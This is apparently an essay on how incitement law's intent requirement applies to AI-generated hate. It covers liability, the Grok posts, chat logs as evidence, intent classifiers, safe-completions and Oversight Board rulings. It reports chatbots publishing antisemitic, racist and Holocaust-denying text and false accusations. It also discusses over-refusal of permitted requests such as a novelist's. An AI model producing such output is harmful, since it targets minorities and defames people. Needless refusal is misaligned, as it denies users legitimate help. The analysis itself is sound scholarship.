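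Ayres and Balkin rely largely on a comparison with human employees. Suppose the campaign manager in case E had left a human assistant in charge, and the assistant had written the leaflet. The assistant would have had an intention, and the campaign might have had to pay for harm he did in the course of his job. With an AI agent, that intention is missing, though the harm is the same. Ayres and Balkin argue that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by substituting a program for a person.

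This argument is convincing on who should pay for damage or fix a dangerous product, but much less so for crimes of incitement. Presuming that a company intends whatever it could have foreseen in effect punishes negligence, which the Rabat test excludes. In the United States, the Brandenburg test makes intent a constitutional requirement, so a legislature cannot drop it.

Objective standards can also make companies too cautious. If a company had to pay whenever a foreseeable misuse occurred, the easiest precaution would be to refuse both the novelist in case B and the man in case A. A standard of reasonable care is better than strict liability here because a court can weigh the value of helping novelists against the risk. But the company has to guess how a court will weigh them, and a refusal rarely leads to a lawsuit.

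In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley considered whether anyone would be liable under existing American law for the kinds of harmful output that testers regularly draw out of models, such as false accusations and instructions for making weapons. They examined defamation, wrongful death and speech that forms part of a crime, and found many obstacles to liability.

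Section 230, the statute that protects websites from liability for what other people post, may or may not protect a chatbot's owner. The answer could depend on technical details, such as how much of the output repeats existing text and how much the model composed. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley conclude that AI should not have blanket immunity, and they urge courts to consider which designs their rulings would encourage.

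That advice is especially relevant to rules that base liability on knowledge. A company that tests its model thoroughly will learn that the model sometimes writes incitement, and a prosecutor can later quote the results, while a company that never tests can claim it didn't know. A standard of reasonable care removes this advantage, because failing to test is itself careless.

### Whose false statement is it?

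Courts have already considered in defamation cases when a company is liable for what its chatbot writes. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It examined the company's fault rather than ChatGPT's intent, and found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent or had known the statement was false. OpenAI's general knowledge that the model makes mistakes was not enough. The court also counted in OpenAI's favor that it had warned users about errors and that the journalist had not believed the story.

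A regional court in Hamburg was more willing to treat a chatbot's words as its company's own. Grok had falsely claimed on X that Campact, a German campaigning organisation, was funded by taxes. In September 2025 the court issued an interim injunction against xAI, holding the company responsible for a statement on Grok's account. Campact wanted the claim to stop, whereas Walters wanted damages. A court can order a company to stop repeating a falsehood without finding that anyone lied, so it can attribute the words to the company without attributing a state of mind. A regulator could order a company to take down a bot's hateful post on the same basis, but a conviction for incitement would also require proof of intent.

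### Grok

The antisemitic posts that Grok published in July 2025 are a good test of attributed intent because xAI disclosed some of the instructions behind them. A few days earlier, xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. After the posts, xAI apologised and blamed a separate software change, live for about 16 hours, that had restored old instructions. These described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and directed it to match the tone of the post it was answering and reply like a human. xAI said that Grok had followed the lead of extremist users as a result.

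None of these instructions mentions Jews or Hitler. They suggest that somebody at xAI wanted a bot that would offend people and blend in with whoever was talking to it. That is very different from wanting to stir up hatred, and a criminal court should not infer such a wish without more evidence.

Carelessness is easier to find. In May 2025 Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. That episode looks more like case D, because somebody apparently wrote the change to steer Grok's answers on a political subject. It also gave xAI a clear reason to test new instructions before Grok used them in public. Failing to do so would be negligent or even reckless, but neither negligence nor recklessness is enough under the Rabat test. Britain's Online Safety Act might not have helped much either, since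 xAI owned both the bot and the network.

Grok posted racist abuse again in March 2026, apparently in response to provocative requests from users. By then xAI could hardly call such posts unforeseeable, which strengthens an accusation of recklessness. But it does not establish purpose, because a company can know that its safeguards sometimes fail, and do too little about it, without wanting them to fail.

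In France, denying Nazi crimes against humanity is an offence in itself. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anybody wanted to move readers to hatred or violence, but they still need a person or company responsible for the statement. In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. The Paris prosecutor's office added the post to an existing investigation of X. In February 2026 prosecutors searched X's Paris offices and summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews in April. They were summoned as managers of the platform, which does not imply that either of them saw the post before it appeared.

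xAI has pointed to other people. In 2026 it sued users, blaming them for what its system had produced. That argument is sometimes right. A man who spends an evening trying to get a chatbot to praise Hitler, and then shares the result, has a clearer intention than anyone at the company. But it does not work against a user who asked when the market opens, and it does not excuse a company that left its bot easy to provoke. A company that blames its users also needs evidence of what they wanted, and often the best evidence it has is the prompt.

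## Can a user's intent be inferred from a prompt?

A prompt seldom shows why a user asked for something, and most incitement offences depend on the reason. The man in case A and the novelist in case B could type the same request and receive the same leaflet.

### How a court works out what someone meant

Nobody can observe an intention directly, so judges and juries infer it from what a person said and did, and from the circumstances. In England, section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967 requires a court to look at all the evidence and draw whatever inferences seem proper. The court does not have to conclude that a defendant intended a result just because it was the natural and probable consequence of his act.

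Courts in incitement cases usually have plenty of evidence about intent. The judge who sentenced Tyler Kay could consider the post, the riots taking place at the time, Kay's other posts and Kay's testimony.

A model that receives a prompt has very little of the evidence that courts use to infer intent. The biggest gap is that the user has not published anything yet and may never do so. Choosing to put a text in front of an audience is some of the best evidence of wanting that audience to respond to it. The model also doesn't know who the audience would be. The same request could produce a leaflet for a writing group or for a town's Facebook group during a riot. The model knows the user's history only from earlier messages or stored notes. It can ask what the text is for, but it cannot call witnesses, and the user does not answer under oath.

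### Ofcom's lower threshold

Moderators on social networks have more evidence of intent than a model does but less than a court, because they judge a post that has already been published but can't question the person who wrote it. Under section 192 of the Online Safety Act, they need only reasonable grounds to infer the required state of mind, and Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) explains how to look for those grounds. According to Ofcom's *Online safety regulatory documents*, the version described here applied from 25 June to 16 November 2026, when a newer one replaced it.

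Ofcom accepts that moderators will not always reach a firm conclusion about what a poster was thinking. It asks them to draw a reasonable inference from the post, enough of the preceding messages to show whether the thread is (for example) dark comedy, the known conventions of the service, and anything a complainant has supplied. For privacy reasons, they should read no more of the earlier messages than they need.

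For stirring up racial hatred, a moderator should treat the mental element as present if the post is likely to have that effect in the circumstances. The defence for unaware posters still applies, but moderators should accept it only if they have positive grounds to believe the poster was unaware, so it does not help a poster about whom they know nothing.

The law requires intent for stirring up religious hatred or hatred based on sexual orientation. Ofcom advises that "clear words are needed" for these offences, although the context can make them clear, and that wanting to stir up disapproval is not enough. Its examples include a post calling on the public to attack people because of their religion and a post claiming that discriminatory or violent treatment of a religious group could "solve" society's problems.

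The leaflet in the five cases would probably pass this test, since it urges readers to drive a religious minority out of town. If the man in case A posted it, a moderator could fairly infer his intention from its wording, because he had read it and chosen to publish it. The wording does not support the same inference about what a user intended when writing the prompt, because the model generated the leaflet's clear language, and a user who typed one vague line may be surprised by the result.

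Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, criticised an earlier draft of the guidance as too restrictive. In *Ofcom's Illegal Content Judgements Guidance*, she argues that online safety law is civil regulation, so moderators should ask only whether an offence is more likely than not. She also objects to treating every repost as a new item and assessing the state of mind of each person who shares it. Ofcom kept this approach. Her example is an intimate image shared without consent, which is just as harmful whoever shares it. The argument is weaker for hatred, because someone may repost a leaflet to condemn it.

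Woods also observes, writing about social networks, that companies make design decisions before the content exists, so they have to think about types of content and cannot wait to examine each item. This applies well to AI companies, which decide in training how a model will treat a type of request, without knowing who will send it.

The June 2026 revision did little to help with AI-generated hatred. It followed the government's decision to make cyberflashing and encouraging serious self-harm priority offences, and the summary of changes in Ofcom's *New priority offences* (2026) covers only those two. The guidance on judging content still defined a bot, much as the draft had, as software that a person has programmed for "a specific or predefined task".

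### Chat logs as evidence

Prompts are more useful after the event, when investigators can read them alongside what the user did. *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* (Levenson, 2026) quotes a lawyer who says suspects often ask chatbots very direct questions because they expect the answers to stay private. Sega's *Разговорите с ChatGPT могат да стигнат до съда*, a Bulgarian newspaper article, reports that a Washington Post review found chatbot logs in 12 public court cases over two years, and that the true number is probably higher. It also reports that a federal judge in New York refused to keep a finance executive's conversations with Claude from prosecutors, because a chatbot is not a lawyer.

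Some of these logs contain a stated plan. Sega reports that OpenAI contacted the FBI after a user described how he intended to hurt his former girlfriend, and that a court later convicted him. Other logs are more ambiguous. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) describes an 18-year-old in Virginia who had asked Snapchat's chatbot, "What if I shot them if they step on my property with hostile intent?" In September 2025, a court sentenced him to 25 years for first-degree murder. On its own, his question could have come from a frightened householder asking about the law on self-defence.

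The timing of a prompt can matter as much as its wording. According to an affidavit in a Florida case Levenson describes, a man asked ChatGPT what would happen to a person put in a rubbish bag and thrown into a dumpster, days before his roommate and another graduate student went missing. Prosecutors charged him with two murders. If he did ask this beforehand, it suggests planning, whereas the same question a week later might come from someone following the news.

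Jurors do not always find chat logs persuasive. Prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht of starting the fire that destroyed much of Pacific Palisades in Los Angeles in January 2025. *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the prosecution showed the jury that he had used ChatGPT to create a picture of a burning city, had asked it why he was always so angry and had raged at the rich. The jury split ten to two in favour of the defence, and the judge declared a mistrial. A retrial is due in October 2026. One juror said that the logs proved nothing and that she talked to the chatbot all the time herself.

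Her objection seems sound. Rinderknecht's lawyer denied that he had started the fire at all, and an angry mood is poor evidence that he did. A log is much more useful for explaining an act that other evidence has already proved.

All these cases concern violence or damage, but this kind of evidence could suit incitement rather well, because the act is a post that anyone can read and the dispute is mostly about intent. Suppose the man in case A admits posting the leaflet but claims it was a joke. If his log shows that he rejected two drafts because they would not get anyone onto the streets, it is hard to imagine more direct evidence of what he wanted. If somebody stole the novelist's leaflet and posted it, her log could also clear her. There is no such log for people who only forward what somebody else generated, such as the Austrian businessman who shared the picture of the frightened girl.

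### What a prompt can support on its own

Before anyone has posted the generated text, the prompt has to be read by itself. A user who asks for hateful text may state a hateful purpose, a harmless one or none, and these prompts support very different conclusions about the user's intent.

A user who asks for "a leaflet that will make my neighbours throw them out" appears to have both of the intentions in the Rabat test, to promote hatred and to move an audience to act, but may be boasting or testing the model. A refusal is still easy to justify, because only a person who wanted help with incitement loses much by it. A conviction would normally require the user to publish the leaflet, though under the English possession offence the prompt could be important evidence even before publication.

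A stated harmless purpose is weaker evidence, because anyone can type one and the model cannot check it. Still, most people who say they are writing a novel probably are, and the claim is stronger evidence if the rest of the conversation supports it. It would be a mistake to treat the statement as either proof or a sign of guilt, since honest users have to explain themselves in the same words as dishonest ones.

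If a user gives no purpose, as in "write a hateful speech about the migrants in our town", we can infer only that they want such a speech. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, paired the same question with different motives. Someone who asks how to light a fire without matches may be learning survival skills, or may want to destroy evidence in a remote area. Under the study's instructions, raters label a request ambiguous if it could reasonably have either a benign or a malicious meaning. By that rule, many requests for hateful text that give no purpose are ambiguous.

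A prompt in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a paper on training safety classifiers, uses a harsher rule. It distinguishes requests about a sensitive topic, which are usually safe, from requests that promote or enable it. This distinction works for a student who asks why propaganda persuades people, but less well for the novelist, who is writing about hatred and needs a text that promotes it, at least within the story.

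A user can also want a text without wanting an audience to act on it. A teacher may want a speech for pupils to analyse, a moderator may need examples to train a filter, and a bored teenager may be curious about what the machine will write. The volunteers who invented hateful posts for Zufall and colleagues wanted hateful text because a researcher had asked for it. Even a user who hates the minority may want the text only for private enjoyment. To infer an intention to incite, one has to conclude that the user wants the text, means to publish it and wants readers to hate or attack people because of it. A request alone is good evidence of the first but weak evidence of the other two.

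### How many flagged users would mean it?

If few users meant to incite, even a fairly accurate classifier would flag mostly innocent people. The following figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose 10,000 users ask for a hateful speech, and 200 of them (2%) intend to use it to incite. A classifier that is correct for 90% of each group would flag 180 of those 200 users and 980 of the other 9,800. Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged users, or about 16%, would intend to incite.

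The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all users who mean to incite. If that share is *p*, the share among flagged users is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

| Users who mean to incite, out of 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Share of flagged users who mean to incite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 999 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 45 | 995 | 5 | 4.3% |
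| 200 (2%) | 180 | 980 | 20 | 15.5% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 900 | 100 | 50% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 90% |

The same classifier could therefore work tolerably on an extremist forum's own chatbot and badly on a general one. If 10% of users are inciters, a flag is as likely to be wrong as right, which falls just short of the "more likely than not" standard that Woods favours. If only 2% are, the classifier would have to make very few mistakes to come near proof. For 95% of flagged users to be inciters, with 180 of the 200 inciters still caught, it could wrongly flag at most nine of the 9,800 other users.

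A court can do better than a classifier because it can combine the flag with other evidence. Among the 10,000 users, the odds that a given user means to incite are 1 to 49. A flag is nine times as common among inciters as among everyone else (90% against 10%), so it raises the odds to 9 to 49, which is the same 16%. A second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength would raise the odds to 81 to 49, or about 62%, and a third would raise the probability to about 94%. This evidence can come from publication, the user's other posts and his testimony, but in practice these overlap, so each adds somewhat less than the calculation assumes.

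How much the errors matter depends on what happens after a flag. If the model asks the user what the speech is for, 980 unnecessary questions are a small nuisance. If the company reports every flagged user to the police, 980 innocent people come under suspicion, and the police have to distinguish them from the 180 who were correctly flagged.

### What experiments on intent have measured

To measure how often inferences about intent are wrong, researchers would need to know what users wanted, and they usually don't know this when they have only the prompts. Instead, they often write the prompts themselves or ask raters what a prompt appears to mean. Both methods provide useful information, but they don't quite measure how accurately a user's intent can be inferred.

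Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to write the prompts for *OpenSafeIntent*. They built 115 sets in which the underlying task stays the same and only the apparent intent changes, from benign to ambiguous to malicious. Each set also has four rewordings of the ambiguous version, for a total of 805 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the intended labels, and then four people checked them, accepting every benign and malicious label and 97.8% of the ambiguous ones.

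These figures suggest an error rate of about 2%, but only on easy cases. GPT-5.4 often made the ambiguous prompts too innocent or too sinister, so the researchers sent those back for correction and threw out sets that still failed. People then agreed about the remaining examples, which shows that a prompt can express an intent clearly if someone writes it for that purpose, but ordinary users don't have to write so clearly.

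The main experiment tested whether 20 models adjusted their help to the user's apparent intent. Uppaal and colleagues scored each reply for helpfulness and gave zero to any unsafe reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.42, and the best, GPT-5.4, reached 0.56. Scores on the malicious prompts were low partly because there is often little help a model can safely offer. But the average for the ambiguous prompts was also only 0.48, and models often changed their behaviour when only the wording of a prompt changed. Hate and harassment was one of the two areas where models stayed safe most consistently across all three versions of a task.

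The ranking calls for a little caution because GPT-5.4, which came first, wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came joint second, graded the replies. They may have placed well because they are good models, but neither was a neutral participant.

In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material. OpenAI's model o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which only sounded slightly more suspicious. For their evaluation, they used an automatic classifier that saw only the prompt to sort about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious. They acknowledge that intent "can be relatively subjective" and that the classifier leaned towards caution, labelling some arguably dual-use prompts malicious.

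This kind of caution does not solve the base-rate problem. In the illustrative example, a stricter classifier might catch 190 of the 200 inciters but wrongly flag 1,960 of the other 9,800 users (20%). Only about 9% of the users it flagged would mean to incite.

*Paved with True Intents* reports that training classifiers to take account of intent improves them. It checks its descriptions of intent by giving a judge the user's prompt and asking whether the description correctly identifies what the user is "trying to accomplish". The judge has no more access to the user's mind than the classifier had. If both read the novelist's request as an attempt to spread hatred, they will agree and both be wrong.

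Human raters face the same limit when they judge hateful language. In *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi point out that the same slur can be an insult, a quotation, a term of solidarity or an object of study, depending on who says it to whom. Detectors that use only the text therefore flag too much harmless dialect and miss coded abuse. They propose judging the whole exchange by how its audience receives it. This might make a better filter, but it is even further from a test of intent, because under their definition a well-meant joke can be toxic, while a hostile message is not toxic if its recipient cannot read it.

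### Judging the reply instead of the user

OpenAI responded by relying less on guesses about what the user wanted. It had trained earlier models to comply or refuse depending on the prompt's apparent intent. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, it introduced "safe-completions", a training method that focuses mainly on whether the model's reply would be harmful.

The training has two stages, as Yuan and colleagues describe it. The model first studies examples that show it how to choose between a full answer, a limited answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. It then produces its own replies, and other models score each one from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (*h*) and for safety (*s*). The reward is the product,

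*r* = *h* × *s*.

A very helpful but clearly unsafe reply might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives it an overall score of 0. A completely safe reply that half meets the user's need would score 0.5 overall. The model learns to be as helpful as it can while staying safe, without first having to decide whether the user intends harm.

The company tested the method by comparing two smaller models that differed only in their safety training, and by comparing o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many respects. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison of the smaller models, the new method improved safety on dual-use prompts and kept it about the same on the rest. Its safe replies to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by over a point on a four-point scale, mostly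 because they offered warnings and alternatives instead of a flat refusal.

OpenAI also showed replies to 2,000 prompts to outside reviewers, who judged them without seeing the company's policy.

| Human reviewers' judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled models: share of replies rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Controlled models: share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 |
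| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: share of replies rated safe | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The results favour the new method, but mostly for requests unlike the leaflet. The human reviewers saw only prompts about illicit behaviour, and most of the dual-use prompts in the wider evaluation were also in that category. Leaving out detail makes those texts less dangerous, because a vague account of car theft is of little use to a thief. A hateful leaflet does harm through its tone and message even when it is vague, and the model cannot leave those out and still supply what the user asked for.

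Answering a safer version of the request may work better. Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers on the original risky topic were often still unsafe, while concrete answers to a safer version rarely were. For the novelist, a model could write the scene in which her character finds the leaflet, with a phrase or two from it and his reaction. For the teacher, it could explain how such leaflets work on their readers. Neither text would help the man in case A much, so the model would not need to know which of the three was asking. The novelist may be annoyed, with some reason, if she wanted the whole leaflet.

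OpenAI's approach still takes intent into account. If a user clearly expresses a wish to do harm, the policy is to refuse politely, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. A stated good purpose, however, does not make a harmful reply acceptable. Treating the two differently makes sense as a matter of evidence, because people have an obvious reason to invent good motives and very little reason to invent bad ones.

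### Everyone who might send the same message

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude usually cannot verify who it is talking to. It advises the model to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message in a given context, and to ask which way of responding would be best overall. Under this approach, Claude should refuse some requests because they are so dangerous, even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, but it can accept others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small.

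Treating a reply as a policy is realistic because a model that answers one request for a hateful speech will answer thousands. In the illustrative example, the policy affects 200 inciters and 9,800 other users. Refusing everyone is better than helping everyone only if the harm from helping one inciter is more than 49 times the benefit of helping one other user. For instructions on making a biological weapon, that ratio would be far higher than 49.

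It is much less obvious for a hateful leaflet. An inciter can write one himself, so the relevant harm is only what the model adds, perhaps speed, polish or fluency in a language he doesn't speak. The figures also depend on the context. On a platform for history teachers, the senders may include hardly any inciters. If a public bot posts its answers straight to a social network, even a harmless user's request can put the leaflet in front of many people. During a riot, both the share of inciters and the harm each could do are likely to rise.

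The method's weakness is that it relies on guessing who the senders are. A company can study how people use its product, but it cannot determine the intentions of ten thousand strangers any better than those of one, and a nervous company may overestimate how many mean harm. It also rarely has to choose between helping everyone and refusing everyone, since a reply such as the novelist's scene may avoid most of the harm while keeping most of the benefit.

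Considering everyone who might send a prompt has one clear advantage over classifying a user's intent, because the model can refuse without accusing anyone. If it refuses to write the novelist's leaflet, the reason is what other people might do with one. A prosecutor who later finds the refusal in her chat log therefore learns something about the company's policy but almost nothing about her.

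## Which rules for AI output and online posts leave intent out?

A model that refuses to help the novelist because of what other people might do with her leaflet is applying an intent-free standard. Such a standard judges text by its content, likely effect or risk, regardless of what anyone meant by it. Facebook's rules on hateful posts mostly work this way, and the big AI companies have written similar rules for their models. Under these rules, intent matters mainly as an excuse that a user can offer, and some of the rules don't allow that excuse.

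### How the Oversight Board uses the Rabat test

The Oversight Board, which Meta created in 2020 to review its decisions about posts, regularly cites the Rabat test, which requires intent for speech to be a crime. It is therefore the body outside the courts that one would most expect to still take intent seriously.

In April 2025 the Oversight Board ruled on three Facebook posts from the riots that followed the Southport murders. *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) describes one as a text calling on people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived, and the others as reposts of images that an AI tool had probably generated. In the first image, a giant white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chased smaller Muslim men, and overlaid text gave a time and place to gather in Newcastle. In the second, four Muslim men, one with a knife, ran after a crying blond toddler outside the Houses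 of Parliament while a plane flew towards Big Ben.

Meta's automated systems had left all three posts up. Once the Board took the cases, Meta's staff removed the text post but kept both images. Meta argued that the first image contained no threat or target, and that the second referred to the man or men whom rumours had falsely blamed for the Southport attack, not to Muslims in general. The Board rejected both arguments and ordered Meta to remove the images.

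The Oversight Board named intent as one of the six Rabat factors but did not examine it separately. It discussed the speaker's status, intent and extent together, and almost entirely in terms of reach. The Board reasoned that during severe disorder, even a post by someone with little influence could spread and do great harm. It added that the toddler image carried the logo of a prominent account, and that journalists had documented that account's false stories about immigrants. This is some evidence of what the account's owners wanted, but much weaker evidence of what the Facebook user who reposted their image wanted. None of the three users accepted the Board's invitation to explain themselves.

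Elsewhere in the decision, the Board attributes a purpose to the toddler picture, calling it a trope "seeking to harness anti-immigrant sentiment". The Austrian judge who convicted a businessman over an AI-generated picture of a frightened girl reasoned similarly. This shortcut matters less for the Board, which was deciding whether a picture should stay on Facebook, than for the judge, who was deciding whether to punish a man.

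The use of AI did not affect the outcome. The Oversight Board said that automatically generating an image "will not change whether it is violating or not", although new tools could make such images far more common. This is easy to accept when the rule concerns content. Under a rule that required intent, the Board would have had to ask whose intent counted: that of the person who typed the prompt, the account that added its logo, or the user who shared the result.

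Meta's policy on violence and incitement covers "statements or visuals representing an intention, aspiration, or call for violence". Here "intention" refers to what a post expresses. For example, a bot's post saying that it will burn down a mosque represents an intention, even if neither the bot nor anyone behind it has one.

### Earlier decisions on intent

The Oversight Board had already upheld a removal despite accepting that the user meant no harm. In December 2020 a Dutch user posted a video of a child meeting Sinterklaas and two adults dressed as his servant Zwarte Piet, with blackened faces and Afro wigs. Facebook removed the video. In *Depiction of Zwarte Piet*, the Board had no reason to doubt that the user simply wanted to share a family celebration, but it upheld the removal because Facebook's rule presumed that any use of blackface was a discriminatory attack.

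Under that rule, intent mattered only if the user was condemning blackface or raising awareness of it. Facebook also required people who relied on this exception to make their intent clear, and warned that it might remove a post if they did not. This put the burden on the user to show a good purpose, whereas in a criminal court the prosecutor has to prove that the speaker had a bad one.

The majority of the Oversight Board favoured a general rule partly because it is easier to enforce. In the majority's view, judging intent across a huge number of posts would require examining each one, with very uncertain results. A minority thought the rule too broad because it made no exception for expression that was not meant to cause harm and did not cause any. They also doubted that the company had shown a precise link between this video, which fewer than 1,000 people had viewed, and the discrimination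 that Black people experience in the Netherlands.

In June 2022 the Oversight Board did make a finding on intent, concluding in *Knin cartoon* (2022) that a post "intends to incite ethnic hatred". A Croatian Facebook page had posted an edited Disney cartoon in which a piper leads rats out of the town of Knin. The rats stood for the ethnic Serbs whom Croatian forces had driven out in 1995. The page had not made the video, so the finding seems to rest on the cartoon's message and the page's reputation for hostility to Serbs. Both kinds of evidence would have been available if a model had generated the cartoon, which suggests that inferring intent is still possible when a known publisher chooses to post AI-made material.

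That finding did not decide the case. The Board considered four Rabat factors and did not believe the cartoon would lead to imminent harm, so the post would not have met the test for a crime. It still ordered removal because, in its view, a company may remove posts under a less strict standard than a state must meet to impose criminal or civil penalties. In the Zwarte Piet case, too, it had accepted that a state could not ban blackface in general, but that a company could if it explained in advance why its policy differed from the rules for states. The Board therefore considers the Rabat factors but can order a post removed even if several of them are missing.

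The Knin case also suggests that ignoring intent can lead to fewer removals, contrary to the common assumption. Users reported the cartoon 397 times, and about 40 Croatian-speaking reviewers decided that it broke no rule. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had instructed reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to evaluate intent, so that their decisions would be consistent. The video never named Serbs, and the reviewers apparently looked for an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. A reviewer who had asked what the page was trying to do would probably have understood immediately what the rats represented.

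### AI-made hate in 2026

The Board's later cases on AI-made hate follow the same pattern. In June 2026 it published a short decision about a digitally created image of a Jewish man laughing with the devil. According to Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026), the company first left the image up, then removed it as hateful conduct after the Board drew attention to it. The stated ground was that the post attacked people because of a protected characteristic, such as religion.

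In September 2026, the Oversight Board ruled on an AI-generated video that showed a Scottish councillor apparently saying that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. The Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) classes the video as hate speech against refugees. PetaPixel's *Meta's Oversight Board Orders the Company to Remove Deepfake Videos From Facebook* (2026) reports that the Board did so because the video attributed criminal and predatory behaviour to refugees as a group.

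Yet the refugees may not have been the poster's main target. According to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the video was part of an album whose caption accused the councillor of tax evasion. The album also contained a video of a protester with apparently fake audio, and a photograph naming women who had held anti-far-right signs. The poster might have used the line about refugees only to humiliate a left-wing politician, and could have argued this in defence if the rule had required an intention to promote hatred of refugees. The poster's purpose did not matter under Meta's rule, and refugees who saw the video would have had the same reason to feel threatened whatever that purpose was.

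A company whose rules leave out intent needs another way to distinguish hateful content from harmless content. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* describes one method, working out from the context whether an animal emoji compares a group of people to animals. After the riots decision, the Board asked for clear criteria for images that portray a group as criminal. In its *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025), Meta agreed only to assess the idea and warned that an exhaustive list of visual signs could be difficult to write. That warning seems right, because people who draw hateful pictures, or prompt a model to draw them, can always find a symbol that isn't on the list.

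### What AI companies forbid

AI companies write usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model, and content standards, which the model or an attached filter uses to determine what the model may produce. Usage policies contain verbs such as "incite" and "promote", which suggest a purpose without requiring one. Content standards usually describe only the text.

Anthropic's 2025 usage policy forbids customers to use its models to incite or promote hateful behaviour, and does not specify a state of mind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats signs of harmful intent in a conversation as one consideration among several. The December 2024 version of Google's generative AI policy forbids people to generate or distribute content that facilitates hatred or hate speech, but Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons.

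OpenAI's moderation tool has a "hate" category for content that expresses, incites or promotes hatred based on characteristics such as race or religion. The tool scores only the text, so the novelist's leaflet and the one in case A would get the same score. OpenAI's safe-completions policy, by contrast, takes account of a stated wish to do harm.

xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 had no specific rule on hate speech. It banned the promotion of critical harm to human life and told users to obey the law. Oddly, this makes intent more important than it is under the other companies' rules, because a user who must only obey the law can rely on whatever intent requirement the local incitement law contains.

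Meta's rules for its own chatbot have been looser than its rules for posts. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document that allowed the chatbot to write statements demeaning people because of protected characteristics. One example the document listed as acceptable was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. As Reuters described it, the permission did not depend on why a user wanted the paragraph. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it was revising it.

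MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs safety benchmarks, counts a response as hateful if it demeans or dehumanises people because of sensitive personal characteristics. Its definition does not mention the user's aim or any likely harm. This suits a benchmark, because the testers write the prompts and do not intend to incite anyone.

### How researchers define hateful output

Researchers at Microsoft and Cornell University compared three definitions of "hate-based rhetoric" for testing AI systems and printed all three in full in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). One came from a 2018 academic coding manual for posts written by people. OpenAI's model o3 drafted the other two, one from a single prompt and one through a simulated discussion among experts.

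The definition based on the manual is the only one that depends on intent. It relies on the "perceived intent of the speaker" and counts slurs as hateful if someone uses them to wound, but for calls to violence, only the audience's understanding matters. Adapting the manual to AI produced an awkward phrase, "System produces language that intends to" attack a group's dignity, which assumes that either the system or its language can intend something.

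Both definitions that o3 drafted leave out the speaker's purpose. The single-prompt version defines incitement as advocating or justifying violence or systemic discrimination in a way that is likely to cause it. The other version cites Article 20(2) among its sources, yet its section on calls for action covers text that merely predicts harm to a group. It also has a category for hateful claims that a model makes unprompted, such as answering a question about cooking with a stereotype about greedy Jewish merchants. That example is very close to the chatbot's reply in case C. People who test models find intent-free definitions convenient because a definition that required intent would probably miss the cooking reply.

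The second o3 definition lists "just joking" and a show of academic objectivity as ways to keep hateful intent deniable when a text insults or threatens a group. People do use such excuses, as Tyler Kay did when he blamed his sense of humour. But a test based on this list could penalise a satirist for truthfully saying that a piece is satire.

All three definitions leave out intent, but an expert on hateful content, who co-authored the paper with Agarwal and colleagues, gave each the lowest mark for clarity, 1 out of 5. That is only one person's judgement, but it weakens the argument that rules about content are easier to apply simply because nobody has to guess what a speaker wanted.

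A model can also learn a definition during training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short ethical comments to about 10% of the documents used to train small experimental models. Another model wrote the comments using a list of values. The entry on hate and incitement covers content that dehumanises or threatens groups or calls for discrimination against them, but allows counter-arguments, education and the documentation of hate "for critical purposes". The commenting model applies this entry by assessing whether "a reasonable member of the targeted group" would experience the text as an attack.

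That question differs from the Rabat test, where the danger is that an audience might turn on the group. A leaflet in polite, statistical language might alarm its targets less than a drunken insult, yet be far more likely to get them driven out of town. The commenting model also received only the text before a randomly chosen point in each document, so it could evaluate a villain's speech without the later chapter in which the villain loses the argument.

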